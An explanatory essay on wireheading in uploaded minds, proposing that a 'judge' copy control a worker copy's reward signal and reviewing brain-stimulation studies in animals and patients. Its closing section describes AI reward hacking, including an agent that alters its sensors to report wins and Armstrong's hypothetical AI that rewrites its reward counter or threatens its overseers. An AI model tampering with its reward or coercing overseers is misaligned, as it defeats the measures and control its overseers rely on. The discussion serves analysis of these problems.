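# Wireheading in uploaded minds, and the use of a supervising copy to control reward for work

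## Uploads, motivation problems and the proposal

An upload is a mind that was once human and now runs on a computer, as software that reproduces the workings of its original brain. Uploads are one kind of digital mind, a term that covers any mind running on a computer. Engineers might also build digital minds from scratch, and these need not resemble human minds. These definitions follow Sotala (2012), *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a survey of what such minds could do that people cannot.

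*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Hanson (1994), gives the usual picture of how an upload would be made. Technicians take a brain apart, identify each small unit in it (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells), and record the unit's internal state and connections. A computer then runs models of all the units together. If each model is good enough, the whole should respond to a given input much as the brain did. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, so long as she understands the language it is written in. The makers of an upload could therefore succeed without understanding how the brain is organised at any level above these units.

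Once a mind is data, a computer can copy its state to a second machine. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as different things happen to them. A snapshot is a saved state from which a computer can restart the upload, an hour or a century later. A reset replaces a running copy with one started from an earlier snapshot, which lacks whatever the running copy learned after that snapshot was saved.

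No human upload exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) says that complete wiring maps exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. It also says that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and that no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Computers can already run models on the scale of a mammal's brain, but only simplified ones (Allen Institute, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*).

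### The motivation problem

Sotala lists procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout as problems that hold human workers back, and argues that a mind without them would have a clear advantage over people. Moving to a computer would not by itself free an upload from these problems, since a faithful copy of someone who procrastinates would procrastinate too.

Wasting time could be a serious problem for uploads that have to earn a living. In the economy Hanson describes, uploads who are willing to be copied go on making copies until wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept, and each copy has to pay for its hardware out of those wages. A copy that idles through half the day may not earn enough to keep running all day. A rich upload with its own hardware could idle as long as it liked, though it might still regret not having written a book. In one online exchange about uploads,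 a participant argued that wasting time is a problem only for those who are short of it, and that a fast upload would run out of encyclopedias and videos because people working at ordinary speed could not make new ones quickly enough. Someone else replied that they tended to waste time creatively, and would probably do more of it at high speed, with or without other people's videos.

A digital mind might have direct access to its own motives, which a person lacks. Sotala mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestions that tired uploads could be reset to a rested snapshot or edited to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Sotala then names two risks of letting a mind alter its own motivation.

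The first problem is wireheading, which Sotala uses to mean that a mind modifies itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. His example is an upload that dreads the death of its friends and relieves the stress by deluding itself that they are always alive. Such a change may persist because the altered mind may no longer want to undo it.

A mind that avoids every delusion of that kind could still face the other risk, that the change leaves it less able to pursue its original goals. Suppose an upload takes up bookkeeping to pay for the time to write a novel, and edits itself to enjoy bookkeeping. The edit works and causes no delusions, but the upload stops caring about the novel. Sotala suggests that a mind could guard against this by trying to prove formally that a proposed change preserves its current goals, or by making modified copies and testing them rigorously before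 it adopts the change. A proof seems infeasible for an upload whose makers ported a brain they did not understand. Testing copies requires less understanding, but it can miss a harm that takes years to appear.

### The proposal

Brains learn partly by reinforcement, in which activity in certain circuits, called the reward signal, makes a mind more likely to repeat what it has just done. In an upload, this signal would be a software process that a program with the right access could switch on at will. Wireheading, in the narrower sense used here, means obtaining the reward signal directly, without the achievement it normally follows. An upload could try to use this to motivate itself, with a burst of reward for each finished chapter. But if the upload controls the signal, only its own resolve stops it from taking the reward without writing the chapter, and lack of resolve was the original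 problem. The proposal is to give control of the signal to a second copy of the same mind.

1. The upload forks into two copies. One of them, the worker, will do the job. The other, the judge, will assess it.
2. The judge receives sole control over the worker's reward signal, and the worker gives up any means of triggering it.
3. The two copies agree on the work: what the task is, and what will count as having done it.
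4. The worker works, and the judge examines the result.
5. If the work meets the agreed standard, the judge releases the reward. If it does not, the judge withholds it.

Hanson's example of an upload with a trade, a contract lawyer, can illustrate the proposal. Her worker copy has forty contracts to check by evening and would ordinarily start at four in the afternoon. Her judge copy reads each contract as it comes back and triggers the reward if the checking is sound. If reinforcement works as it usually does, after some days the worker will start in the morning and check carefully, because careful checking has led to reward.

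The judge is a copy of the same procrastinator, and nobody is stimulating its reward circuits, but the scheme is still plausible because the judge has the easier job. Reading a checked contract takes less effort than checking one, and people who cannot start a task can often tell whether somebody else has finished it. The judge also gains nothing directly when the worker is rewarded, so it lacks the worker's temptation to give the reward early. How much easier judging is depends on the task, and a judge who must redo a mathematical proof to check it has the same work to do as the worker.

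### Where the idea comes from

The earliest statement of the idea for uploads appears to be two sentences in a reader's comments on a draft of Sotala's survey. Sotala had put the draft online for comment under the title *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*. Among other additions, the reader suggested the ability of an upload to wirehead itself and so be rid of problems of motivation and akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement). The reader added in brackets that perhaps a separate copy could judge when the "real" mind deserved a reward for taking care of a task. At the moment of the fork, neither copy has a better claim to being the real one.

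This reader saw wireheading as a tool, but the published survey describes it only as a danger, and Sotala's discussion of motivation does not mention the judging copy.

Marvin Minsky had described a similar arrangement within a single brain. In *B-Brains*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain is connected only to the A-brain, which it watches and influences. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it stop. If A does something that B considers good, B makes A remember it, which is close to reinforcement under supervision. But Minsky's B is a component that exists only for this task, whereas the judge is a whole person with the worker's memories up to the fork and presumably other things it would like to do.

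In the online exchange about wasted time, one participant proposed suspending any copy that was wasting time. Another liked the idea of several copies of themselves competing for computer time, but expected it to go badly because some copies would eventually game the measure they were competing on.

The biological version dates from 2022, when a participant in another online discussion argued that akrasia is a much bigger problem than most people think, and that a person who wants to be truly effective must outsource part of their reward function. The participant suggested that researchers work in pairs, with one controlling an electrode in the other's reward centre, and compared this to Focus, from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. Focus is an induced condition in which people care about nothing except their assigned speciality, and in the novel it is a form of slavery.

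Respondents were interested but wary. One preferred jhana, a state of absorbed happiness that some meditators reach, and imagined recording the brain activity of about a thousand people in that state, averaging the recordings, and inducing the result in researchers. This respondent thought people would work better once they had had their fill of happiness. The proposer answered that electrodes already work in humans, while nobody knows whether a meditative state would transfer, and that American regulators have approved deep brain stimulation. That approval is for disorders such as Parkinson's disease, not for rewarding healthy people for work. The electrode was meant to reinforce behavior rather than produce happiness, since people can be driven toward something (wanting) without enjoying it (liking). When someone asked for proof that this worked, the discussion could draw on old experiments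 in which patients pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

The respondent who favoured jhana had other doubts about the electrode. Reward might attach to only some parts of research, so that the researcher came to love running experiments, for example, but still could not face writing them up. People who start hacking their own motivation might spiral downward. And if a person is something like a set of competing drives, the electrode would strengthen the drive to do research, but the other drives would still conflict with it. Someone also predicted that the arrangement would help with AI safety by quickly supplying examples of misaligned incentives.

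Outside control at least partly answers the worry about a downward spiral, since the researcher with the electrode does not operate it. The other two doubts apply equally to uploads. An upload would need no surgery, software could time the reward signal exactly, and the supervisor would remember the excuses the worker made before the fork. None of these people worked out the scheme, so anyone who wants a complete design has to combine scattered suggestions like these and supply most of the detail.

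### What the proposal takes for granted

The scheme first requires a faithful emulation, with working reinforcement and connections that change as the mind learns. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. A simulation of a person would not be enough for the proposal, because it could complain of boredom without having any circuit that produces boredom or any that a reward could act on.

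Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely lack neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole populations of neurons behave. One of these is dopamine, which has a central part in reward. Hanson expected that uploads that were not quite good enough, for instance because the model got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Motivation may well be among the last things that emulations reproduce correctly.

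The proposal also assumes that someone can find the upload's reward circuits and write to them. Hanson's uploads come with wiring for reading and writing the whole state of the brain, but someone with access to every cell would still need to know which ones to change. Sotala grants that modifying itself may be harder for an upload than for a mind that engineers designed to be easy to modify. Still, the proposal requires much less than a full theory of the brain. Sotala notes that an upload might imitate the effects of drugs or neurosurgery, and surgeons can place an electrode without knowing how the surrounding tissue computes anything. If stimulating a region rewards a living brain, then driving the corresponding region of a faithful emulation should reward the upload. It may be harder to ensure that the judge can write to those circuits while the worker cannot, because the worker is also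 software and has a strong reason to look for a way to write to them itself.

The proposal also requires copies to be cheap. Sotala writes that copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it, and Hanson's copies are ready for work at once, with no childhood or training to pay for. But the judge needs hardware too. If the judge runs at the worker's speed for a fraction *f* of the worker's time, the pair uses 1 + *f* times the computing of a single upload, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if the worker gets more than 1 + *f* times as much done as it would have done unsupervised. A judge who watches for a tenth of the time must therefore raise output by more than 10 per cent, which seems modest if the worker is a habitual procrastinator. With a judge who watches throughout, output must more than double. Cheap copying also gives the owner of the hardware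 an alternative, which is to leave everyone unsupervised and run more procrastinators. That alternative is weakest for work that can't be divided among copies, such as a single long proof or a novel.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume for the sake of argument that a suitably built digital mind could be conscious. The discussion of worker and judge needs the same assumption about uploads, which is disputed. Hanson acknowledged that some people would doubt whether an upload feels anything, and replied only that it must act as if it did, since it acts like the original brain. Whether supervised reward would get the contracts checked depends only on how the worker acts, but the worker can enjoy its reward, or suffer when the judge withholds it, only if it is conscious. Even if uploads are not conscious, what the copies owe each other would remain an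 open question because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness.

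## What stimulating the reward system does

The proposal relies on a reward signal to get the worker to do its job, but "reward" can mean at least three things: reinforcement, wanting and liking. Someone who buys a good peach learns to go to that stall (reinforcement), goes back the next day for another (wanting), and enjoys that one too (liking). An observer can measure wanting by how hard an animal works to get something. The three usually occur together, but they are separate processes, so triggering one may not trigger the others.

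In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported that rats would work for electric current to certain parts of their own brains. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a commentary on their paper, credits them with giving a physical location to reward, which had been a largely theoretical notion in the psychology of learning until then. The rats' behavior was evidence of reinforcement and probably of wanting. It didn't show that they felt pleasure, but the public soon took the location to be the brain's pleasure center.

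Reinforcement is easy to demonstrate. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* describes an experiment in which eight mice were each given two levers. For the first two half-hour sessions, pressing one lever produced only a visual cue, pressing the other did nothing, and the mice didn't press either very much. From the third session, pressing the first lever also triggered just over half a second of light pulses, which made dopamine neurons fire because the experimenters had made those neurons sensitive to light, a technique called optogenetics. The mice pressed that lever more often, and the increase began to level off by the fifth session. They had learned to repeat an act, but the number of presses doesn't measure whether they enjoyed the result.

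### Expected and unexpected reward

How much a reward teaches depends on how far it differs from what the mind expected. The difference is the reward prediction error:

δ = r − V

Here *r* is the reward received and *V* is the reward expected. A positive error strengthens the tendency to do whatever came just before, and a negative error weakens it. Suppose the contract lawyer's worker copy expects a reward of 3 for a checked contract and receives 5. The error is +2, and the worker becomes more inclined to check contracts. Once it expects 5, receiving 5 gives an error of 0 and leaves that inclination unchanged. If the judge then withholds the reward, the error is −5, which discourages whatever the worker did last.

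Recordings from monkeys suggest that one source of this signal is the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of midbrain neurons, many of which release dopamine. *Role of the primate ventral tegmental area in reinforcement and motivation* (Arsenault, Rima and colleagues, 2014) describes the area as helping to regulate learning and motivation partly by sending prediction errors to the rest of the reward system.

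In principle, an engineer could change either side of the formula. If the stimulation adds to *r*, the worker learns to expect it and the error shrinks toward zero, as it does with food or wages. If the stimulation sets δ directly, every burst registers as better than expected, even when the worker predicted it, and the expected value of the act keeps climbing. Real electrodes may do some of both. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016), monkeys chose between two cues by looking at one of them. Both cues predicted the same drink, but one also predicted stimulation of dopamine neurons. The stimulation increased the neurons' response to the drink and made the monkeys value its cue more, even though the drinks were the same.

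### Rats at the lever

Olds and Milner first noticed that a rat kept going back to the part of its enclosure where it had received current. They then let rats deliver the current to themselves. HedWeb's *James Olds* includes Olds's recollection of the first rat in the lever box. After two to five minutes of learning, the rat pressed the lever about once every five seconds, and each press delivered about a second of current. After half an hour the experimenter turned the current off. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

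Rats also press the pedal when they receive no current. In one box, where a rat would step on the pedal while looking out of the only opening, rats with no current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. The first rat's rate was roughly 700 presses an hour. Later experimenters placed electrodes along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that connects the midbrain with reward regions further forward, and one of their rats averaged more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours.

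*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, describes rats running uphill over hurdles, enduring shocks from an electrified grid, and pressing a lever for a day or more until they dropped from exhaustion, all for stimulation of this tract. The effect depended on where the electrodes were. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down sharply after four to eight hours.

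The best-known result concerns food. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague studied how the chance to stimulate the septal area or the hypothalamus affected hungry rats' pressing for food. In experiments of this kind, a rat has access to both food and stimulation for a limited time each day, and some rats chose stimulation so consistently that they starved. This shows that rats can choose stimulation over a strong natural reward when they have to give up some of one to get the other. It does not show that rats would stop eating if food were always available, because these rats could eat only during the session and lost eating time whenever they pressed for stimulation.

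A signal that keeps a rat running over hurdles should also be able to get an unmotivated uploaded lawyer to start work. But the exhausted rats were as tired as any animal that had pressed a lever all day, and had only stopped acting on their fatigue. An upload that ignores its fatigue in the same way may keep checking contracts long after it has begun to miss problems in them.

### Wanting what hurts

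The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue in their incentive sensitisation theory of addiction that wanting can separate from liking. On this theory, an addict may want a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or enjoying it less. Berridge and his collaborators have since produced this separation in rats by stimulating the central amygdala, a region that receives dopamine from the midbrain.

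Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, paired this stimulation with sugar for some rats and with cocaine for others. The first group pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and the second did the reverse. A third group received the stimulation when they approached a metal rod that gave electric shocks, and these rats went back to the rod and shocked themselves repeatedly. They also sought out cues they had learned to associate with the shocks.

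Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the rod experiment in *Wanting what hurts* to find which cells were responsible for the attraction. A laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod about three times on the first day and less than once on average by the third. Many of them kicked bedding toward it, as rats do with things that threaten them. Rats with light-sensitive neurons throughout the region took about 16 shocks on the first day and still took about 13 on the third. Stimulating only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor produced about as much attraction. Stimulating two other cell types produced none, although those groups were small (four rats and eight).

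On the fourth day the experimenters kept the rod on but left the laser off. Contacts fell immediately, to about 22 per cent of their earlier level in the first group and under 15 per cent in the D1 group. On the fifth day they turned the laser back on, and most of the attraction returned. The wanting depended mostly on current stimulation, and little of it had become a lasting habit.

The laser stimulation seems to have made the rod itself attractive, and was not just a reward the rats collected there. To test whether the rats put up with the shocks because they liked the laser, Nguyen and Berridge let them trigger it harmlessly, by poking their noses into a hole or touching a spout. About 60 per cent did so, some at very high rates. The rats that would not work for the laser alone still averaged about 14 shocks a day at the rod, against about 17 for those that would.

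The argument is good but not conclusive. The difference between the two kinds of rat was not statistically significant, but it ran in the same direction in both groups. With fewer than twenty rats in each, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link. Other experimenters have found the stimulation itself more reinforcing. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus*, rats licked empty bottles to earn stimulation of the same region. Rats also cannot report whether a shock has stopped hurting. The experiments do establish that an animal can eagerly pursue something that would not normally be enjoyable.

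The same stimulation can also have quite different effects in different settings. When Warlow and colleagues paired it with a signal for unavoidable shocks in a test of fear learning, the rats became more defensive, but when they paired it with something innocuous, it had no particular effect either way. The effect depends partly on what the animal is doing at the time and what is in front of it, so the circuit does not contain a fixed quantity of reward that a designer could turn up.

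### Patients who stimulated themselves

The human cases are few and badly controlled, but they are valuable because people can say what stimulation feels like. Most come from Tulane University in New Orleans, where the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into the brains of 26 patients between 1950 and 1952 and continued with others for decades. Hooper and Teresi (1986) report in *The Orgasmic Brain* that some of the first patients had epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or severe pain, but most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000), a history that concentrates on the programme's ethics, reports that press and professional accounts praised the programme for almost twenty years before public criticism began in the early 1970s.

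In one story about these patients, a man kept pressing for up to 2,000 responses after the experimenters had turned off the current. The story probably comes from *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man* (Bishop, Elder and Heath, 1963), published in *Science*. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes the experiment but does not mention the 2,000 presses, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. The subject was a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures, some of which the researchers classed as rewarding and others as aversive. He had a lever and a button, and the researchers varied which electrode each one activated and how strongly. Koivuniemi and Otto count this as mind control because the researchers intended to change his behaviour and never reported that he had agreed to it.

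If the figure is right, it is far from what Olds saw in his first rat, which gave up after about seven presses. It would be less unusual compared with the squirrel monkeys in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980), which were slow to stop pressing without current unless the bar was at the limit of their reach. A patient could make many unrewarded presses without enjoying himself. Habit may explain them when pressing takes almost no effort, and he may also press because he hopes that the current will come back or because the doctors seem to expect it.

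Heath himself drew attention to this gap in his 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The patients are probably the two men in an account by the physiologist José Delgado, which survives online as HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. One of them had narcolepsy and carried a stimulator with a counter for seventeen weeks. He most often pressed the button for the septal area, near the front of the brain, and said that it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and often felt impatient and anxious. The same button greatly relieved his narcolepsy. This is about the most encouraging human evidence for treating tiredness by stimulation, although narcolepsy is a different problem from procrastination.

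Hooper and Teresi also describe a patient who stimulated his septal area about 1,500 times an hour. He seems to be the man Heath called B-19, who protested whenever the staff took the device away. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, he was 24 and had a history of depression, epilepsy and drug abuse. His reports of pleasure and warmth suggest that he liked the stimulation as well as wanted it.

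In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues published the case of a woman who kept stimulating her own brain after it had stopped relieving her pain. *The Erotic Button*, an essay that retells the case, says she was 48 and had years of severe back pain that drugs and surgery had failed to relieve. Surgeons put an electrode into her thalamus, which relays sensation to the rest of the brain, and it helped for about six months. Four years later they tried a second site, and she found that she could bring on an erotic sensation by adjusting the controls. The pain relief faded again, but she went on using the stimulator for about two years. She would leave it on at 75 per cent of full power and every few minutes turn the dial rapidly up to 100 and back.

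She called the feeling "pleasant discomfort", and it took her close to orgasm without ever reaching it. For most of the two years she did nothing but stimulate herself. She stopped washing, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to take the device away, then demanded it back. Her full-scale IQ fell from 99 to 88, and her score on a memory scale fell from the mid-nineties to 64. The stimulator may not explain all of this decline, because she also had chronic pain and years of treatment. Asked about the case for the essay, Berridge remarked on the gap between the sensation she described, which nobody would choose, and how intensely she wanted to repeat it. Her surgeons had chosen the site to relieve pain, so an engineer could also produce a compulsion in an upload by accident, even while avoiding its best-known reward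 circuits.

Stimulation can also lift mood without creating an apparent craving. Koivuniemi and Otto quote a report by Delgado and two colleagues on a reserved epileptic patient whose caudate nucleus they stimulated. He became friendly and talkative within thirty seconds, then began telling jokes and singing loudly. The euphoria lasted about ten minutes and returned on each of three occasions. Nothing in the report suggests that he wanted more stimulation. If he enjoyed it without wanting it, his case is close to the reverse of the thalamic patient's.

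A more hopeful reading of the Tulane work is that compulsive self-stimulation is a symptom of misery. In the student essay *Wireheading*, Taylor (2012) argues that people who were not depressed did not stimulate themselves compulsively, even when they could, and that most people are satisfied with a moderate amount. Taylor adds that people with hypomania, a mild and often productive form of mania, are happier and more motivated than average, so raising someone's mood might well make them do more.

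The first claim has little support. It is based on Heath's remark, in an interview with Hooper and Teresi, that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they are feeling good. That was the impression of an experienced clinician, but he had no comparison group of healthy volunteers, and he had an interest in how people saw his work. The worst cases do fit the claim, since B-19 had a history of depression and the thalamic patient had chronic pain and a history of alcohol abuse. But almost any case would fit, because nearly everyone who was given an electrode was ill. Hypomania alters much more than mood, so its effects on work are poor evidence about the effects of stimulating the septal area. A procrastinating upload need not be depressed, but after a morning spent avoiding forty contracts it would not be feeling especially good either, so it is unclear whether Heath's remark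 would apply to it.

### Changing a monkey's mind

The macaque study by Arsenault and colleagues comes closer to what the judge is supposed to do, because the experimenters controlled the stimulation and used it to favour one choice over another. PsyPost's *Activation of brain region can change a monkey's choice* (2014), a reprinted hospital press release, describes the method. The team used magnetic resonance imaging to guide fine electrodes into the ventral tegmental area. A monkey looked at a white square, then at either of two pictures, such as a star and a ball, and the team recorded which picture it looked at more. They then stimulated the monkey whenever it looked at the picture it had looked at less, and it soon preferred that one. When the team switched the stimulation to the other picture, the preference switched back.

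In a second experiment the monkey made no choices. It watched a video for twenty minutes while the two pictures appeared in random order, one every five seconds, and stimulation accompanied the picture it had liked less. In a later test it preferred that picture. The picture had gained value just by appearing with the stimulation. Reinforcement of an act cannot explain this, since the monkey had done nothing to earn the stimulation.

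Wim Vanduffel, the senior researcher, told Motherboard that the monkeys would not work for stimulation alone, so the team had to give them juice to keep them at the task. If the same is true generally, it suggests that the judge's signal would only influence which task a worker chose once it was already working. Something else, such as wages or interest in the work, would have to get it to work in the first place.

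The limit Vanduffel reported is probably not general. He was answering a reporter's question and did not describe a separate test, and he stressed that the method depends on reaching enough neurons. Other monkeys, including the squirrel monkeys of Rolls and colleagues, have worked for current alone. *The Convergence Model* passes on an unpublished story about macaques with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle that would not let go of the device that triggered the current. The experimenter could not pull it from a monkey's grip and had to wait, until a mechanic at the air-force base rigged up a motor from an aircraft's landing gear to pull it away. The story is second-hand, but the results from lever-pressing rats make it easy to believe. Vanduffel's limit may reflect his electrodes more than what stimulation can do. Software would not have that limit in an upload, because it could drive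 every relevant neuron at once.

Scans from the same study showed that both juice and stimulation activated the monkeys' dopamine system. Activating it took considerably less current than changing what the monkeys chose, so an engineer tuning such a signal in an upload might see its reward circuits respond as expected but find its behaviour unchanged.

### Stimulation and effort

A procrastinator usually knows that the work is worth doing but has trouble acting on that knowledge. Another macaque study from Vanduffel's group suggests that the brain handles knowing and acting at least partly separately. Neuroscience News' *Researchers Reversibly Disable Brain Pathway in Primates* reports that the group temporarily switched off the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, a reward region in the front half of the brain. The monkeys became less willing to make a large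 effort, but they learned from rewards as well as before. A worker whose learning circuits were well supplied with reward might similarly learn exactly which acts the judge rewards and still not get started.

In recent experiments, Nguyen and Berridge tested effort more directly by putting an opaque barrier about the size of a shoebox between their rats and the shock rod. In twenty minutes, rats with light-sensitive neurons throughout the amygdala region climbed over and took a shock about 12 times on average, the D1 rats about 10 times, and control rats between one and two times. The barrier was new to the rats, so they were not repeating a trained movement. Stimulation near a goal made them willing to overcome an unfamiliar obstacle to reach it, which is roughly what the worker would have to do under the proposal.

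The effects of silencing or stimulating the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, depend heavily on the exact site. *Functional Heterogeneity within the Primate Ventral Striatum for Motivational Regulation* (2025) reports that silencing the front part with drugs left macaques listless, while silencing the rear part produced behaviour that resembled a compulsion. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026), experimenters stimulated 56 sites in two monkeys while each monkey decided whether to accept an object on offer. The current made acceptance more likely at some sites and less likely at others. The effects were clearest for objects of middling value, as one would expect if the current mainly affects close decisions.

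Evidence from people is thinner. Neuser, Teckentrup and colleagues (2020), in *Vagus nerve stimulation boosts the drive to work for rewards*, affected how hard people worked for rewards by stimulating a nerve that connects the brain with the internal organs, not the reward system itself. The most detailed recent clinical report, BBRF's *Unique Opportunity to Personalize Deep Brain Stimulation for Severe Opioid Use Disorder* (2026), concerns craving. It describes a 25-year-old man whose electrode in the nucleus accumbens had kept him off opioids for several years. When an infection forced his doctors to remove the pulse generator, his cravings came back. While the device was off, the team showed him images of drugs and found a pattern of activity in one part of the accumbens that rose with the craving. They then stimulated that part at half the earlier dose, and the craving was still under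 control six months later.

The team warned against generalising from one patient with several other disorders, but his case shows that stimulating a reward region can make someone want something less. That might suit an upload better than a burst of reward for each finished contract, because a person who puts off work is often drawn to something else. Weakening the pull of the encyclopedia could help as much as strengthening the pull of the contracts.

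### From brains to uploads

There is good evidence, from several species and more than one method, that a timed signal could change what a faithful upload chooses. Surgeons get one or two attempts at placing an electrode, but an upload's engineers could start copies from the same snapshot, try a different site in each, and compare the results, although each copy would be a person.

Timing is harder to carry over. A delay of one second between a lever press and the current can weaken a rat's pressing. A worker may take an hour to check a contract, and the judge cannot assess the work until it is handed in, so the reward may reinforce handing in contracts more than checking them. A human mind can understand that a reward is for the whole morning's work, which a rat presumably cannot. But these experiments don't show how far that understanding affects what is reinforced, rather than just what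 the worker thinks the reward is for. Value can also attach to whatever is present when the signal arrives, as it did for the monkeys that watched the video. The worker might therefore come to love the sight of the judge's messages without feeling any differently about contracts.

The judge also couldn't tell from a full day's output whether the worker was happy. A worker that checked forty contracts might have enjoyed each reward, or it might have been in something like the thalamic patient's state, unable to stop and not enjoying it much. The judge would have to ask, and a worker that wanted the next reward badly enough might not answer honestly. How happy the judge should try to make the worker is an ethical question that electrode studies can't settle.

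The evidence is weakest on the quality of the work. Animals in these experiments pressed levers, looked at pictures, licked bottles and climbed over a box, and none of these tasks could be done carelessly. The two patients who stimulated themselves most intensively were not doing skilled work at the time, and one of them became less capable of it. The experiments therefore give the contract lawyer some reason to expect her worker copy to start work in the morning. For careful checking, she is relying on the judge to tell good work from bad, and on the worker's reward circuits to respond to the difference.

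## What counts as wireheading

The word "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. From 1969 on, his stories featured characters called wireheads, who run current into the pleasure centres of their own brains and usually die because they neglect everything else. AI researchers later borrowed the word for machines that seize control of their own reward.

In this report, a mind wireheads when two conditions hold:

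1. Something sets off the mind's reward signal by acting on the signal itself, bypassing the events and beliefs that ordinarily set it off.
2. The achievement that the signal is supposed to mark has not happened.

A reward is direct if it meets condition 1 and unearned if it meets condition 2. Wireheading is reward that is both direct and unearned. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* compares it to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that determines how satisfied the agent is. The achievement needed to earn a reward depends on the reward. The pleasure of dinner is earned by eating, and the worker's reward is earned by meeting whatever standard the two copies agreed on.

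### Other definitions

Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), defines wireheading as triggering the reward system directly instead of acting on the environment in the ways that normally bring reward. This is close to the definition above, but he applies it very widely. His examples include coffee, forged banknotes, students who bribe their teachers, paid product reviews and sex with contraception. In all of them, he writes, people get the reward without the productive behaviour. But "productive" means different things in different examples. The student cheats a school that wanted her to learn something, whereas contraception bypasses the reproduction that sex evolved to produce, and a couple who use it may have exactly what they wanted.

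A formal version appears in Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A referee looks at the state of the world, *s*, and issues a reward equal to that state's true value, *u*(*s*). Before the reward reaches the agent it passes through a function *d*, which stands for whatever the agent has done to its own sensors:

r = d(u(s))

Normally *d* passes the referee's reward to the agent unchanged. Suppose the agent plays chess and is rewarded 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win. A more intelligent one may notice that it can alter its sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board, and then *d* returns 1 for every input. The formula shows exactly where the tampering occurs, but the modeler must decide in advance which part of the world *d* represents.

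Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, wanted a definition that needs no such decision. On his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving toward a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. He imagines an AI with the task of raising air pressure. It might rewrite its reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire, take over the world's barometers, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. He counts all of these as wireheading. He does not count filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because that really does raise the pressure, though the AI would still have failed its makers. The boundary is not sharp, since the domes could grow and merge until they enclosed the planet.

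Armstrong also holds that whether a program is wireheading depends on what the observer wants from it. If all anyone wants from a game-playing program is a high score, a program that finds a strange way to raise the score has done its job. Likewise, the worker can wirehead only relative to some agreed task. But Armstrong's category is wider than the one in this report, since it includes a worker that threatens the judge into releasing the reward. Here that counts as gaming the judge, because the signal still comes through the judge's decision and a lock on the reward circuits would not prevent it.

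### Six cases

Constant bliss on demand is the plainest case of wireheading. The upload asks for reward and gets it, and nothing else has to happen.

Directly producing the feeling of having proved a theorem, when there is no proof, is also wireheading, even though it may seem more respectable than bliss because the feeling is of a particular achievement. If the upload believes that it has a proof, it is also deluded.

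Delusion alone is not wireheading under the definition above, because the comfort it gives is unearned but not direct. Sotala's upload, for example, relieves its dread by believing that a dead friend is alive, so its comfort comes in the ordinary way, from a belief. Sotala still calls this wireheading, Yampolskiy has a category of indirect wireheading for sensory illusions, and Armstrong's definition would probably include the upload's delusion, since a belief about a friend is a narrow channel for tracking the friend. The distinction matters in practice because a judge with sole control of the reward signal prevents the worker from wireheading, but the worker could still persuade itself that it had finished the contracts.

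A direct reward released after an hour's real work is not wireheading, however artificial the signal, because the worker earned it. The judge's only job is to decide whether a reward was earned, which depends on the task the copies agreed on. If the task was to check contracts and the worker spent the hour staring at the first page, a reward for that hour is unearned.

Someone who takes a stimulant to finish a report is mostly not wireheading, contrary to what Yampolskiy says about caffeine. The drug may act directly on the brain's reward system, but the person still has to write the report, and the drug makes that easier. Taking the pill may also bring a small reward of its own, and that part is wireheading. Someone who keeps taking the pills when no report is due is taking them for that reward.

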